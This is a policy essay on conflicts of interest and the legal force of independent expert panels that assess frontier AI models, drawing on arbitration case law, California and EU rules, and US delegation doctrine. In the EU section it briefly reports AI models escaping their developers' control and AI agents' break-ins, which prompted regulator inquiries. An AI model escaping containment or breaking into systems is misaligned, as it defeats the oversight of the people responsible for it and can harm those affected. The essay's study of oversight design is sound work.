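In *Eurocom*, the claims consultant who sent RICS a "pre-emptive rejection list" worked for a firm called Knowles, and RICS then appointed Anthony Bingham as adjudicator. When Cofely, a construction company, read that judgment, it was in arbitration against Knowles, with Mr Bingham as the arbitrator. Cofely had hired Knowles to pursue claims over energy systems at London's Olympic Park, and Knowles now wanted at least £3.5 million in fees. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators had appointed Mr Bingham at Knowles's request, over Cofely's objection.

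Cofely asked Mr Bingham how often he worked on cases involving Knowles. It took months to get the answers, which Hamblen (2016) sets out in *Cofely Limited v. Anthony Bingham et al.* Over three years, Mr Bingham had received 137 appointments as an arbitrator or adjudicator. In 25 of them (18 per cent), Knowles was a party or represented one. Those cases brought in £284,594 of his £1,146,939 in fees (25 per cent), an average of about £11,400 per case, compared with about £7,700 for the others.

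He had decided 18 of the 25 cases in favour of Knowles or its client. That figure alone proves little, since claimants may win just as often before other arbitrators. The way Knowles had sought appointments was more worrying. It had asked for someone who was both a quantity surveyor and a barrister, and Cofely pointed out that only 5 of the 109 people on RICS's list were both surveyors and practising barristers. In 16 of the 25 cases, Knowles had also asked the appointing body to exclude other candidates.

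Mr Bingham responded by calling a hearing that neither side had requested. He repeatedly asked Cofely's barrister "so what?" and later ruled that he had no conflict. Fenwick Elliott's *Conflict of interest* lists his evasive and defensive replies among the factors that counted against him. Keating Chambers' *Cofely Ltd v Anthony Bingham and Knowles Ltd* (2016) reports that the judge found apparent bias and said he would order Mr Bingham's removal if he did not resign. McNair Chambers' *Recent Decisions in English Courts on Arbitrator Bias* calls this a rare success. Cofely did not allege actual bias. It would probably have lost if Mr Bingham had been sitting as an expert under a contract that did not mention independence.

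The danger is that a party can influence whether the expert gets future appointments. Suppose an AI expert earns $40,000 per case and expects five more cases from a developer. If an unwelcome finding would halve that number, the expert would lose 2.5 × $40,000 = $100,000 in expected fees, more than twice the fee for the present case. The developer cannot impose that loss if an outside body assigns the cases.

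Members of a standing panel might get all their determination work from one developer, a far higher share than the 18 per cent in *Cofely*. That is acceptable if the developer controls neither their pay nor their reappointment. A fixed, non-renewable term would be safer still, although the panel would lose experienced members sooner.

### The IBA's red, orange and green lists

The International Bar Association (IBA) publishes guidelines that sort arbitrators' conflicts by seriousness. They do not bind courts, but lawyers use them widely. The 2024 edition has four lists:

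| List | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator must not serve, even if both sides agree | A significant financial interest in a party or in the outcome |
| Waivable red | The arbitrator may serve if both sides know the facts and expressly agree | Earlier advice on the dispute; a close relative with a significant financial interest in the outcome |
| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose, and may serve if nobody objects in time | Two or more appointments by the same party in three years; a public statement of position on the case |
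| Green | The arbitrator need not disclose | A published opinion on a general issue; a trivial shareholding in a listed company |

Courts look at the facts behind a listed conflict. In *W Ltd v M Sdn Bhd* (2016), an arbitrator's law firm earned substantial fees from a company connected with one of the parties, a situation then on the guidelines' non-waivable red list. The arbitrator did almost no other work for the firm and had not known about the connection. Mondaq's *Keep calm and carry on arbitrating* explains that the Commercial Court disagreed with the guidelines and left the award in place.

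The waivable red and orange lists work because the parties have opposing interests. If an arbitrator in a construction dispute once advised the builder, the owner has reason to object. A developer and the cloud company that sells its models might both welcome an expert who once advised the developer, and could quickly waive the conflict. For AI, the outside body should also have to consent to any waiver, and its silence should not count as consent.

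### What California enacted

California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Their conflict-of-interest rules are among the most detailed yet written for this work, though neither law makes an auditor's answer binding on a developer.

California's SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, AI auditors that the state designates as competent to assess AI risks. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets an organisation take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Designation also depends on whether the organisation is operationally and managerially independent of that company. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the detailed criteria, so they could become stricter. Developers do not have to hire such an organisation, and *Newsom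 Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

An early draft of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified its model. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the enacted law only lets a court treat an audit as relevant evidence. These changes make a favourable report less valuable to a developer and so give it less reason to shop for one. The law also prevents a developer from paying its assessor more for a good result, but the developer can still choose its assessor and replace it the year after a bad result.

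AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering, which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The enacted version, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has four main rules on conflicts:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
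- It may not audit anything that it materially designed, built or ran for the company.
- An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while working on the audit.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed that ban, so an auditor can now accept an offer the day after signing the report, as long as nobody discussed it beforehand. The final law also narrowed the ban on hiring recent employees as auditors. One draft covered anyone who had held any job at the company in the previous year, but the final law would let a recently employed sales manager audit the company's safety controls. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's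 standards count as meeting all these rules.

Developers and auditors have some reason to complain. The phrase "reasonably be expected to impair" is vague, and a small nonprofit may need a lawyer to apply it to each donor. Registration also requires a fee and paperwork, even though most AI audits don't yet have settled standards. But the agency has more than two years to clarify the rules, and the vague wording lets it deal with conflicts that nobody has listed.

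A private determination that a model has crossed a biological threshold would probably not count as a covered audit, because it concerns the model's abilities and not the company's controls. A contract should therefore include the four rules and the lost 12-month ban. But California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a job, so the ban may need a statute to work there.

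### Sorting the conflicts in AI

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of gaps. The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not those who used to or are about to.

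Combining the IBA's approach with California's rules gives this division for a binding panel:

| Connection | Disqualifies | Needs disclosure | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares or options in the developer or a direct rival, including a partner's | A fund concentrated in AI companies | A broad index fund |
| Jobs | A current job, job talks, or relevant work for the developer in the past 12 months | Older or unrelated work | An unanswered message from a recruiter |
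| Rivals | Current paid work for a direct rival | Work for one in the past three years | An ordinary subscription to a rival's product |
| Grants and credits | Money the developer can withdraw, if the expert's post depends on it | Other grants, computing credits and donations from staff | Free access open to everyone |
| Future access | Access that the developer can end if it dislikes the finding | Access under a fixed contract | Public access |
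| Own work | Designing the test or safeguards under review | Taking part in an earlier finding | Using the same public benchmark |
| Personal ties | A partner, close relative or housemate at the developer | Close friends there, or a shared office | Acquaintances |
| Opinions | A public statement that this model has or has not crossed the threshold | Campaigning for or against the developer | General views on AI risk |

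Experts can easily sell most shares, so there is little reason to let them hold shares in a developer they assess. If a finding cuts the developer's share price by 4 per cent, an expert with $500,000 of its shares loses $20,000. An expert with a $300,000 pension fund that has 2 per cent of its money in the developer loses $240. A ban on any holding would exclude nearly everyone with a pension once the large developers are in the main indexes. Former employees are a harder case because they often keep shares for years after leaving and may be unable to sell them until the company lists on a stock exchange. A waiting period doesn't remove this conflict, so they should not serve until they have sold their shares.

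Job talks with the company being assessed should also disqualify an expert. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that one of the evaluators in the autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The answer to the checklist question was still "No" because the evaluator did not yet work there. California's rule would have barred this person from a covered audit. One conflicted evaluator in a team that discloses the conflict does not make the team's conclusion wrong, and METR's finding was not favorable to Anthropic. But a binding panel might have only five votes, so its members should not be discussing jobs with the company they are judging.

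Past employment needs a gentler rule because it is also the source of much of the expertise. Another of Bak-Coleman's examples is a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask authors to disclose interests from the past few years, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. That period is reasonable for disclosure but too long for a ban, since somebody four years away from a laboratory knows little about how it trains models today.

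Work for a rival can bias an expert in either direction. The rival gains if a finding delays the developer's launch, but it also benefits from a lenient precedent before its own next release. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it.

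On the panels that write treatment guidelines for American heart specialists, a doctor with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. This is a good compromise, and an AI panel could treat engineers from a developer's rival the same way, provided that they have no access to the developer's secrets.

### Donations, credits and access

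Grants are a difficult case because even the evaluators that refuse payment from developers depend on people with an interest in AI. Transluce, a nonprofit, is unusually open about this in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money from AI companies themselves in 2025 and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. But 32 per cent of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6 per cent came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees.

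The Anthropic share, at 32 per cent, is larger than the 25 per cent of income in *Cofely*, but the two are not equivalent because the donations were unrestricted, the donors do not choose Transluce's cases, and the policy rejects any money that gives a funder editorial control. Still, many of the donors presumably own Anthropic stock, and a finding that hurt the company would leave them with less to give. It would be more worrying if one donor provided most of the money than if a hundred people did. For a binding finding about Anthropic, it would be safer to let Transluce run tests and leave the vote to others.

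Computing credits from a developer are less of a conflict if they pay only for the evaluation. An expert has to run the developer's model, and charging a nonprofit full price would mainly reduce the number of tests. Credits for an evaluator's other research are closer to a gift. The simplest solution is a contract that requires the developer to supply whatever computing the panel asks for, with unused credits expiring when the case ends.

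The need for future access is probably the conflict of interest that affects the most evaluators. An evaluator whose whole research programme depends on access to unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that have them. In October 2026, Anthropic let six METR evaluators into its offices with access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, which is an improvement on earlier terms that allowed a veto. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

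Disqualifying everyone who needs access to a developer's models would exclude nearly all the best testers. Expert determination makes that access a right. If the developer must admit whichever experts the appointing body sends, it cannot punish an unwelcome finding by refusing access. It could still be less helpful with an evaluator's other projects, and the reason would be hard to prove. To discourage this, the contract could require that if the developer reduces a panel member's access within a year of a finding, it explain why to the appointing body.

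### Friends and opinions

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stand aside if its employees who deal with Anthropic were held to an auditor's standard of independence. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Bak-Coleman (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the same names and funders recur across the evaluators' boards. These criticisms are fair, but a small research field will always contain many friendships. An expert whose partner or housemate works for the company being assessed should be disqualified, and other friendships should be disclosed.

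General opinions about AI risk should not count as a conflict. Almost everyone who knows enough to serve has a view on how dangerous AI is, and a panel without such views would consist of people who had not thought about the question. These views also matter less because the contract fixes the threshold and the standard of proof in advance. An expert who has already publicly called the model under review safe or dangerous should count as having a conflict, because changing position would be embarrassing.

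The competence test that asks candidates to judge older models would also help identify bias. Estimates that were consistently too high or too low would show a measurable bias, whatever its origin, and would be better evidence of it than an old blog post.

### Too few unconnected experts

Strict rules can exclude most of the experts in a small field. Suppose 60 people have the skills to serve, there are four large developers, and each person has a 25 per cent chance of a disqualifying tie to each developer. A rule against ties to the developer under review would leave about 45 people (60 × 0.75), while a rule against ties to any of the four would leave about 19 (60 × 0.75⁴), assuming the ties are independent. Those 19 would be divided among model testers, statisticians and two or three kinds of hazard specialist, so they would barely fill the seats and reserves, and the result of a random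 draw would be easy to predict.

The EU applies the stricter rule to the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The European Commission's call for candidates (2025) requires members to be independent of every AI provider when they apply and throughout their term. This rule is easier for an advisory panel to meet, because it can draw on university researchers and does not have to run every test itself.

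For evaluators that developers hire, the EU's AI Office is working on a scoring system instead. In July 2026 it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises the result. The proposed system would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office said its views could change. The exercise did not cover the scientific panel or experts the Commission appoints, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

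Scoring evaluators on skill and independence suits a market in which a developer must choose among imperfect evaluators, because scores reward gradual improvement. For a binding finding, scores would be risky if high skill could make up for low independence. A brilliant tester who owns $500,000 of the developer's shares, for example, should score zero overall. A minimum standard for each quality would keep skill from offsetting such a conflict, and the scores could then rank everyone who met both standards.

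The pool of experts can also grow. Security researchers, drug-trial statisticians and academic virologists mostly have no ties to AI developers, and model testers are the only panel members whose field normally has such ties. On a panel of five with two model testers, the other three members could meet the stricter rule from the start.

### Paying and assigning the experts

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows the problem of an evaluator being paid by the company it evaluates. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding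 would be better than paying for the work directly, but that neither existed yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company under review or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is a large company and might easily survive losing Anthropic's business, but the team doing the evaluation might not. The firm also has its own reasons to want Claude to seem safe to its clients. It could reasonably help with testing, but it should not vote on a binding finding.

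Paying experts from a pooled fund would separate their fees from the developer under review. Ten reviews a year at $1.5 million each would cost $15 million, which is small compared with the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest, though that sum covers more than evaluation. Developers could contribute in proportion to their spending on training. A developer that supplied 40 per cent of the money could still threaten to withdraw its $6 million, so contributions should be non-refundable and cover several years. Pooling would not remove interests that all the contributors share, such as an interest in lenient thresholds, so an outside body should run the fund and some of the money should be public.

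The method of payment can also create a conflict of interest. Experts who charge by the hour gain from long cases, while those on a fixed fee gain from finishing early, perhaps before they have tested the model with enough prompts. An annual retainer, plus a daily rate up to a limit that the outside body can raise, would reduce both problems. As SB 813 requires, no part of the pay should depend on what the experts conclude.

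Having an outside body assign the experts is at least as important as pooling fees. If Knowles had paid into a common fund but could still have influenced who sat on its cases, Mr Bingham would have had the same apparent interest in pleasing Knowles. With assignment but no pooling, the developer can still argue over bills or pay late, though an advance deposit largely prevents this. If a contract can include only one of the two, it should be assignment.

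Waiting periods are useful, but they burden experts. METR currently estimates that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 110 days, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. A tester who spent that year away from AI would return badly out of date, so former employees should be able to spend the 12 months testing other companies' models. The wait after serving on a panel is a heavier burden, because a developer may pay several times what a university does. The fund could cover part of the difference, and would probably have to in order to attract younger testers.

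Mixed panels limit the harm from an undetected conflict of interest, but only when the result is not close. The panel with estimates of 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 per cent has a median of 15, so it narrowly declares a crossing under a 10 per cent standard. If the member at 60 secretly wants to help the developer and writes 1 instead, the median falls to 8 and the panel no longer declares a crossing. With honest estimates of 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, the same false answer would lower the median only from 20 to 15, and the panel would still declare a crossing. Appointing one person friendly to the developer and one hostile to it is not an adequate substitute for excluding both, because nobody can be sure that their biases are equal.

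Publishing the experts' interests takes little effort and makes every other rule easier to enforce, because journalists and rivals will notice what a form leaves out. Disclosure should cover everyone in the pool and happen before the draw, so that the names of the experts chosen for a case can stay private for as long as necessary. But disclosure does not remove a conflict, and an expert may feel freer to favour a friend after declaring the friendship. The outside body therefore needs the power to remove an expert within a few days and appoint a reserve.

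If a serious conflict comes to light only after the finding, the contract should not automatically void the finding and waste months of work. The members' first estimates, written privately before any discussion, can show whether the conflicted vote mattered. If the other four split three to one, no replacement could have changed the majority and the finding can stand, unless the conflicted member also ran the tests the others relied on. If they split two to two, a reserve should review the evidence and cast the deciding vote, and the developer's precautions should stay in force until then.

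## Can a regulator give the binding decision to independent experts?

A regulator needs a legal power to give experts the binding decision, and developers need a broader right to challenge that decision than they would have under a contract. When a contract makes an expert's decision binding, English courts let arguable mistakes stand because both sides agreed to accept them. Regulation also binds developers that object to it, so consent cannot justify such narrow court review.

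The European Union has the most developed procedure so far. Its AI Act sets a threshold, and a panel of 60 independent experts can warn that a model has crossed it. The panel only advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, which makes the decision. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the work.

### How the EU classifies a model

The Act's threshold is "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most advanced models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

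The first route relies mainly on the Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A model that needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations crosses that threshold a little over a quarter of the way through training. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. A developer that has planned the whole run will usually know this before training starts.

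When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For example, the training may have gone so badly that the model is no better than much smaller ones. The Commission must reject arguments that are not well enough supported, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

The second route covers models that use less compute. If a better-designed model reached the same abilities with 6 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could designate it, on its own initiative or after a warning from the panel. The Commission would use criteria including the model's size, training data and number of registered users.

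A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and every six months after that, but only if it gives detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. This wait is reasonable if the original decision was right, but a developer that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court.

Systemic risk covers much more than whether a model gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen. Once the Commission has classified a model, its developer still makes most of the judgments about which specific dangers it poses. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

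### Review by the EU courts

A developer has two months to challenge a designation in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The designation stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. Suspension requires proof of serious and irreparable harm, and lost sales rarely qualify.

The courts look for a "manifest error of assessment" in technical decisions. The phrase resembles the exception in English contracts, but the courts' review goes further. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a packaging merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. They also check that the Commission heard the company and gave reasons.

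Suppose a finding depends on how to count 30 novices who dropped out of a trial. An English court would uphold a contractual expert's choice of method as long as it was arguable. An EU court would probably also accept whichever method the Commission chose, but it could annul the decision if the Commission had overlooked the dropouts or had not explained how it treated them.

Outsiders have far less chance of getting a case heard. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), someone challenging a decision addressed to another party has had to show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A charity that thought the Commission had wrongly accepted a developer's arguments would almost certainly fail this test. The people at risk are therefore no better able to challenge a decision than they would be under a private contract. A warning from the scientific panel is one of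 the few ways to get the Commission to reconsider.

### The 60 experts

The European Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the Commission describes most of them as academics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interest, their own or a close family member's, that others might reasonably see as compromising, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. These declarations are important because the contract rule covers the individual expert but is less clear about someone whose employer tests models for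 a developer.

At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have one to three members, if it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary fields. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, blamed these quotas on pressure from national governments. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready for the work, and wanted specialists who had tested frontier models while working outside the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation* (2024) had defended the minimum of one member per country, arguing that it gave fair representation and still left about half the seats open.

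The published list supports the institute's view more than Zenner's. All 27 member states have at least one expert, including Malta and Cyprus, and 49 of the 60 members count towards the four-fifths rule, which requires 48. But the list also includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research. The quotas do less damage on a panel of 60 than they would on a panel of five. Usually only three members, a rapporteur and two contributors, work on each task, so the Commission can choose specialists for it. But the whole panel votes on formal warnings, so some members will have to rely on colleagues who know the subject better.

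### What the panel can do

The panel cannot demand documents from a developer directly. A rapporteur must first get the support of a third of the members (20 people) and show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission can ask the developer, and only the rapporteur and the two contributors see the answer. By contrast, an expert under the ICC's rules can require the parties to hand over any documents the expert thinks necessary.

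The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Under *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert requires a majority of all members, which is 31 votes. The Future of Life Institute had argued that a larger majority was too high a bar for a warning with no automatic effect.

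Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding information, testing the model and requiring the developer to reduce the risk. It can also close the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give the panel reasons when it refuses an information request, but does not require reasons for closing an alert. The institute had asked for a public summary of the Office's response to each alert, but the final text left this out.

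Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for an alert the Office did not want. A small fund that the panel controlled would fix this.

No public record shows that the panel has issued a qualified alert, and the Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings up to 25 November 2026 mention none. The regulation does not clearly require alerts to be public, so the panel may have issued one that was not published. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until ten months of that year had passed.

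The panel has been useful in other ways. It held a special meeting on 9 October about AI models that had escaped their developers' control, and met in person for the first time on 23 November. Between those meetings, members contributed to the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case where a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed.

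The Commission has strong powers of its own. Since 2 August it has been able to demand access to models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible had only 36 staff. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the summer's break-ins by AI agents, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

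### Could the EU make the panel's finding binding?

The EU would have to amend the Act to give experts the binding decision, and a 1958 judgment limits how much power it could delegate. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers for using scrap. In *Meroni v High Authority*, the Court of Justice annulled a demand that an Italian steelmaker pay the charge. It held that an EU authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers, which a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The delegate must also meet the same duties as the authority, such as giving reasons.

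The Court has since applied this rule more flexibly to public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency. The legislation specified when the regulator could act and what it had to consider, and the courts could review its decisions.

The wording of the question therefore affects whether the EU can lawfully delegate it. If the panel is asked "Does this model pose a systemic risk?", it has to decide how much risk the public should accept, which is close to what *Meroni* forbids. A court would be more likely to accept asking the panel whether a model at least doubles novices' success at listed tasks, with a stated comparison group and standard of proof, because the legislature would already have made the policy choices and the panel would only measure and judge the result.

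When a large bank fails in the EU, specialists can write the decision while an accountable body keeps legal responsibility for it. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up a rescue plan, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to the parts that involve discretion. In June 2017 the Board planned the sale of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to its rival Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same day. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the plan had taken legal effect only through this endorsement, so shareholders had to challenge the Commission's decision. A panel of AI experts could work the same way, though the Commission would need more than 24 hours to review the results of a biological trial.

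### Limits in the United States

American courts restrict laws that give government power to private people, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. The Court objected especially because the businesses given this power might have interests that conflicted with those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which the industry proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

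A government body can keep control of a decision without redoing the experts' work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company to estimate how much telephone companies should pay towards service in poor and rural areas. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the proposed charge takes effect. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *FCC v Consumers' Research* (2025) because the company advises and the FCC keeps control. A private AI panel could probably issue findings on the same terms.

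It would be riskier to let a private panel's finding bind before any official could review it. In *Alpine Securities v FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the private body that polices American stockbrokers probably could not expel a firm before the government's securities regulator had a chance to review the decision. The court reasoned that the firm might be out of business by the time the review took place. A two-week delay to one model is much less severe than expulsion. But a company with only one product could make a similar argument, so an official should be able to suspend a finding within days.

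Making the experts government employees solves only part of the problem. In *United States v Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the director of the patent office, whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval, must be able to review the decisions of the office's judges in patent disputes. A government AI panel that could stop a release would probably need similar supervision.

Constitutional due process also requires fair notice, a chance to respond and a neutral decision-maker. In *Tumey v Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received money only if he convicted. Engineers from a rival developer should therefore not vote on a binding finding. A panel also could not make private inquiries and show nobody the results, as the English expert can. It would have to give the developer its main evidence, though it could perhaps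 keep some test questions secret.

Britain has fewer obstacles. In 1996 Parliament gave private adjudicators the power to bind construction companies, and British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much. Human rights law would still entitle a developer to have an independent court review a finding.

### Four degrees of force

A law can give an expert finding four different degrees of force:

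| Force of the finding | What follows when the panel finds a crossing | Nearest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The regulator may do nothing, without explaining why | The EU's qualified alert | Officials can ignore it at little cost |
| Advice the regulator must answer | The regulator acts or publishes its reasons by a deadline | The EU's treatment of scientific opinions on animal feed | Officials can still refuse |
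| Presumption | Precautions start unless the regulator objects in time | The FCC's telephone charges | A busy regulator may approve everything |
| Binding finding subject to review | Precautions start, and only a court or a review panel can lift them | British construction adjudication | Nobody answerable to voters can correct it |

Regulators sometimes reject even very clear advice. In November 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a non-binding vote on whether one favourable trial was enough to show that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June on a different basis, that it reduced protein deposits in the brain. Three of the advisers resigned, although the approval may have been defensible.

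A regulator will find it harder to disregard its experts if it must answer them with reasons. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed although its scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The EU's lower court upheld the ban, holding that the institutions could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave specific reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. Pfizer could challenge those reasons in court because the ban applied to its product. If the AI Office closed an alert from its expert panel, the developer would have no reason to sue and an outsider probably could not, so a duty to answer would need a deadline and a requirement to publish the answer. The duty would be a small burden, and the EU could adopt it without giving the panel any power that *Meroni* forbids.

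A presumption would also keep a model restricted when the regulator is slow or short of staff, because precautions would start automatically after a panel's finding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American framework that would require a government evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block the release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late, so how well the rule worked would depend on the agency's staffing.

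Letting officials overrule an expert panel can do more harm than good, even if they show no favouritism. Suppose ten models in 100 have crossed a threshold, and the panel judges 84 per cent of both dangerous and safe models correctly. On average, it correctly flags 8.4 of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags 14.4 of the 90 safe ones. If officials overturn a quarter of these findings at random, they clear 3.6 safe models and 2.1 dangerous ones. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed crossing does nine, this prevents 3.6 units of harm and causes 18.9. Officials would have to be over five times as likely to overturn a wrong finding as a right one to do more good than harm. They might manage this if they had new evidence, but probably not if they only reread the panel's report.

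### The American proposals

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly. A California Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813 quotes his proposal that a qualified third party test every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model fell short of high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed". If the rules followed the aviation example, a government agency would presumably give that order, using the third party's tests as evidence.

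The policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay gives evaluators a weaker role. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly and give it an unredacted risk report and access to their most capable models. This would be an improvement, since METR did not get to try Anthropic's unreleased models for its autumn assessment. But the evaluator would only advise, by publishing a review in which it agrees or disagrees with the developer. As quoted, the framework also lets the developer choose its evaluator.

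OpenAI argued in September that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing some training runs. It has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require independent audits, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with other members of both parties (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside the American bill.

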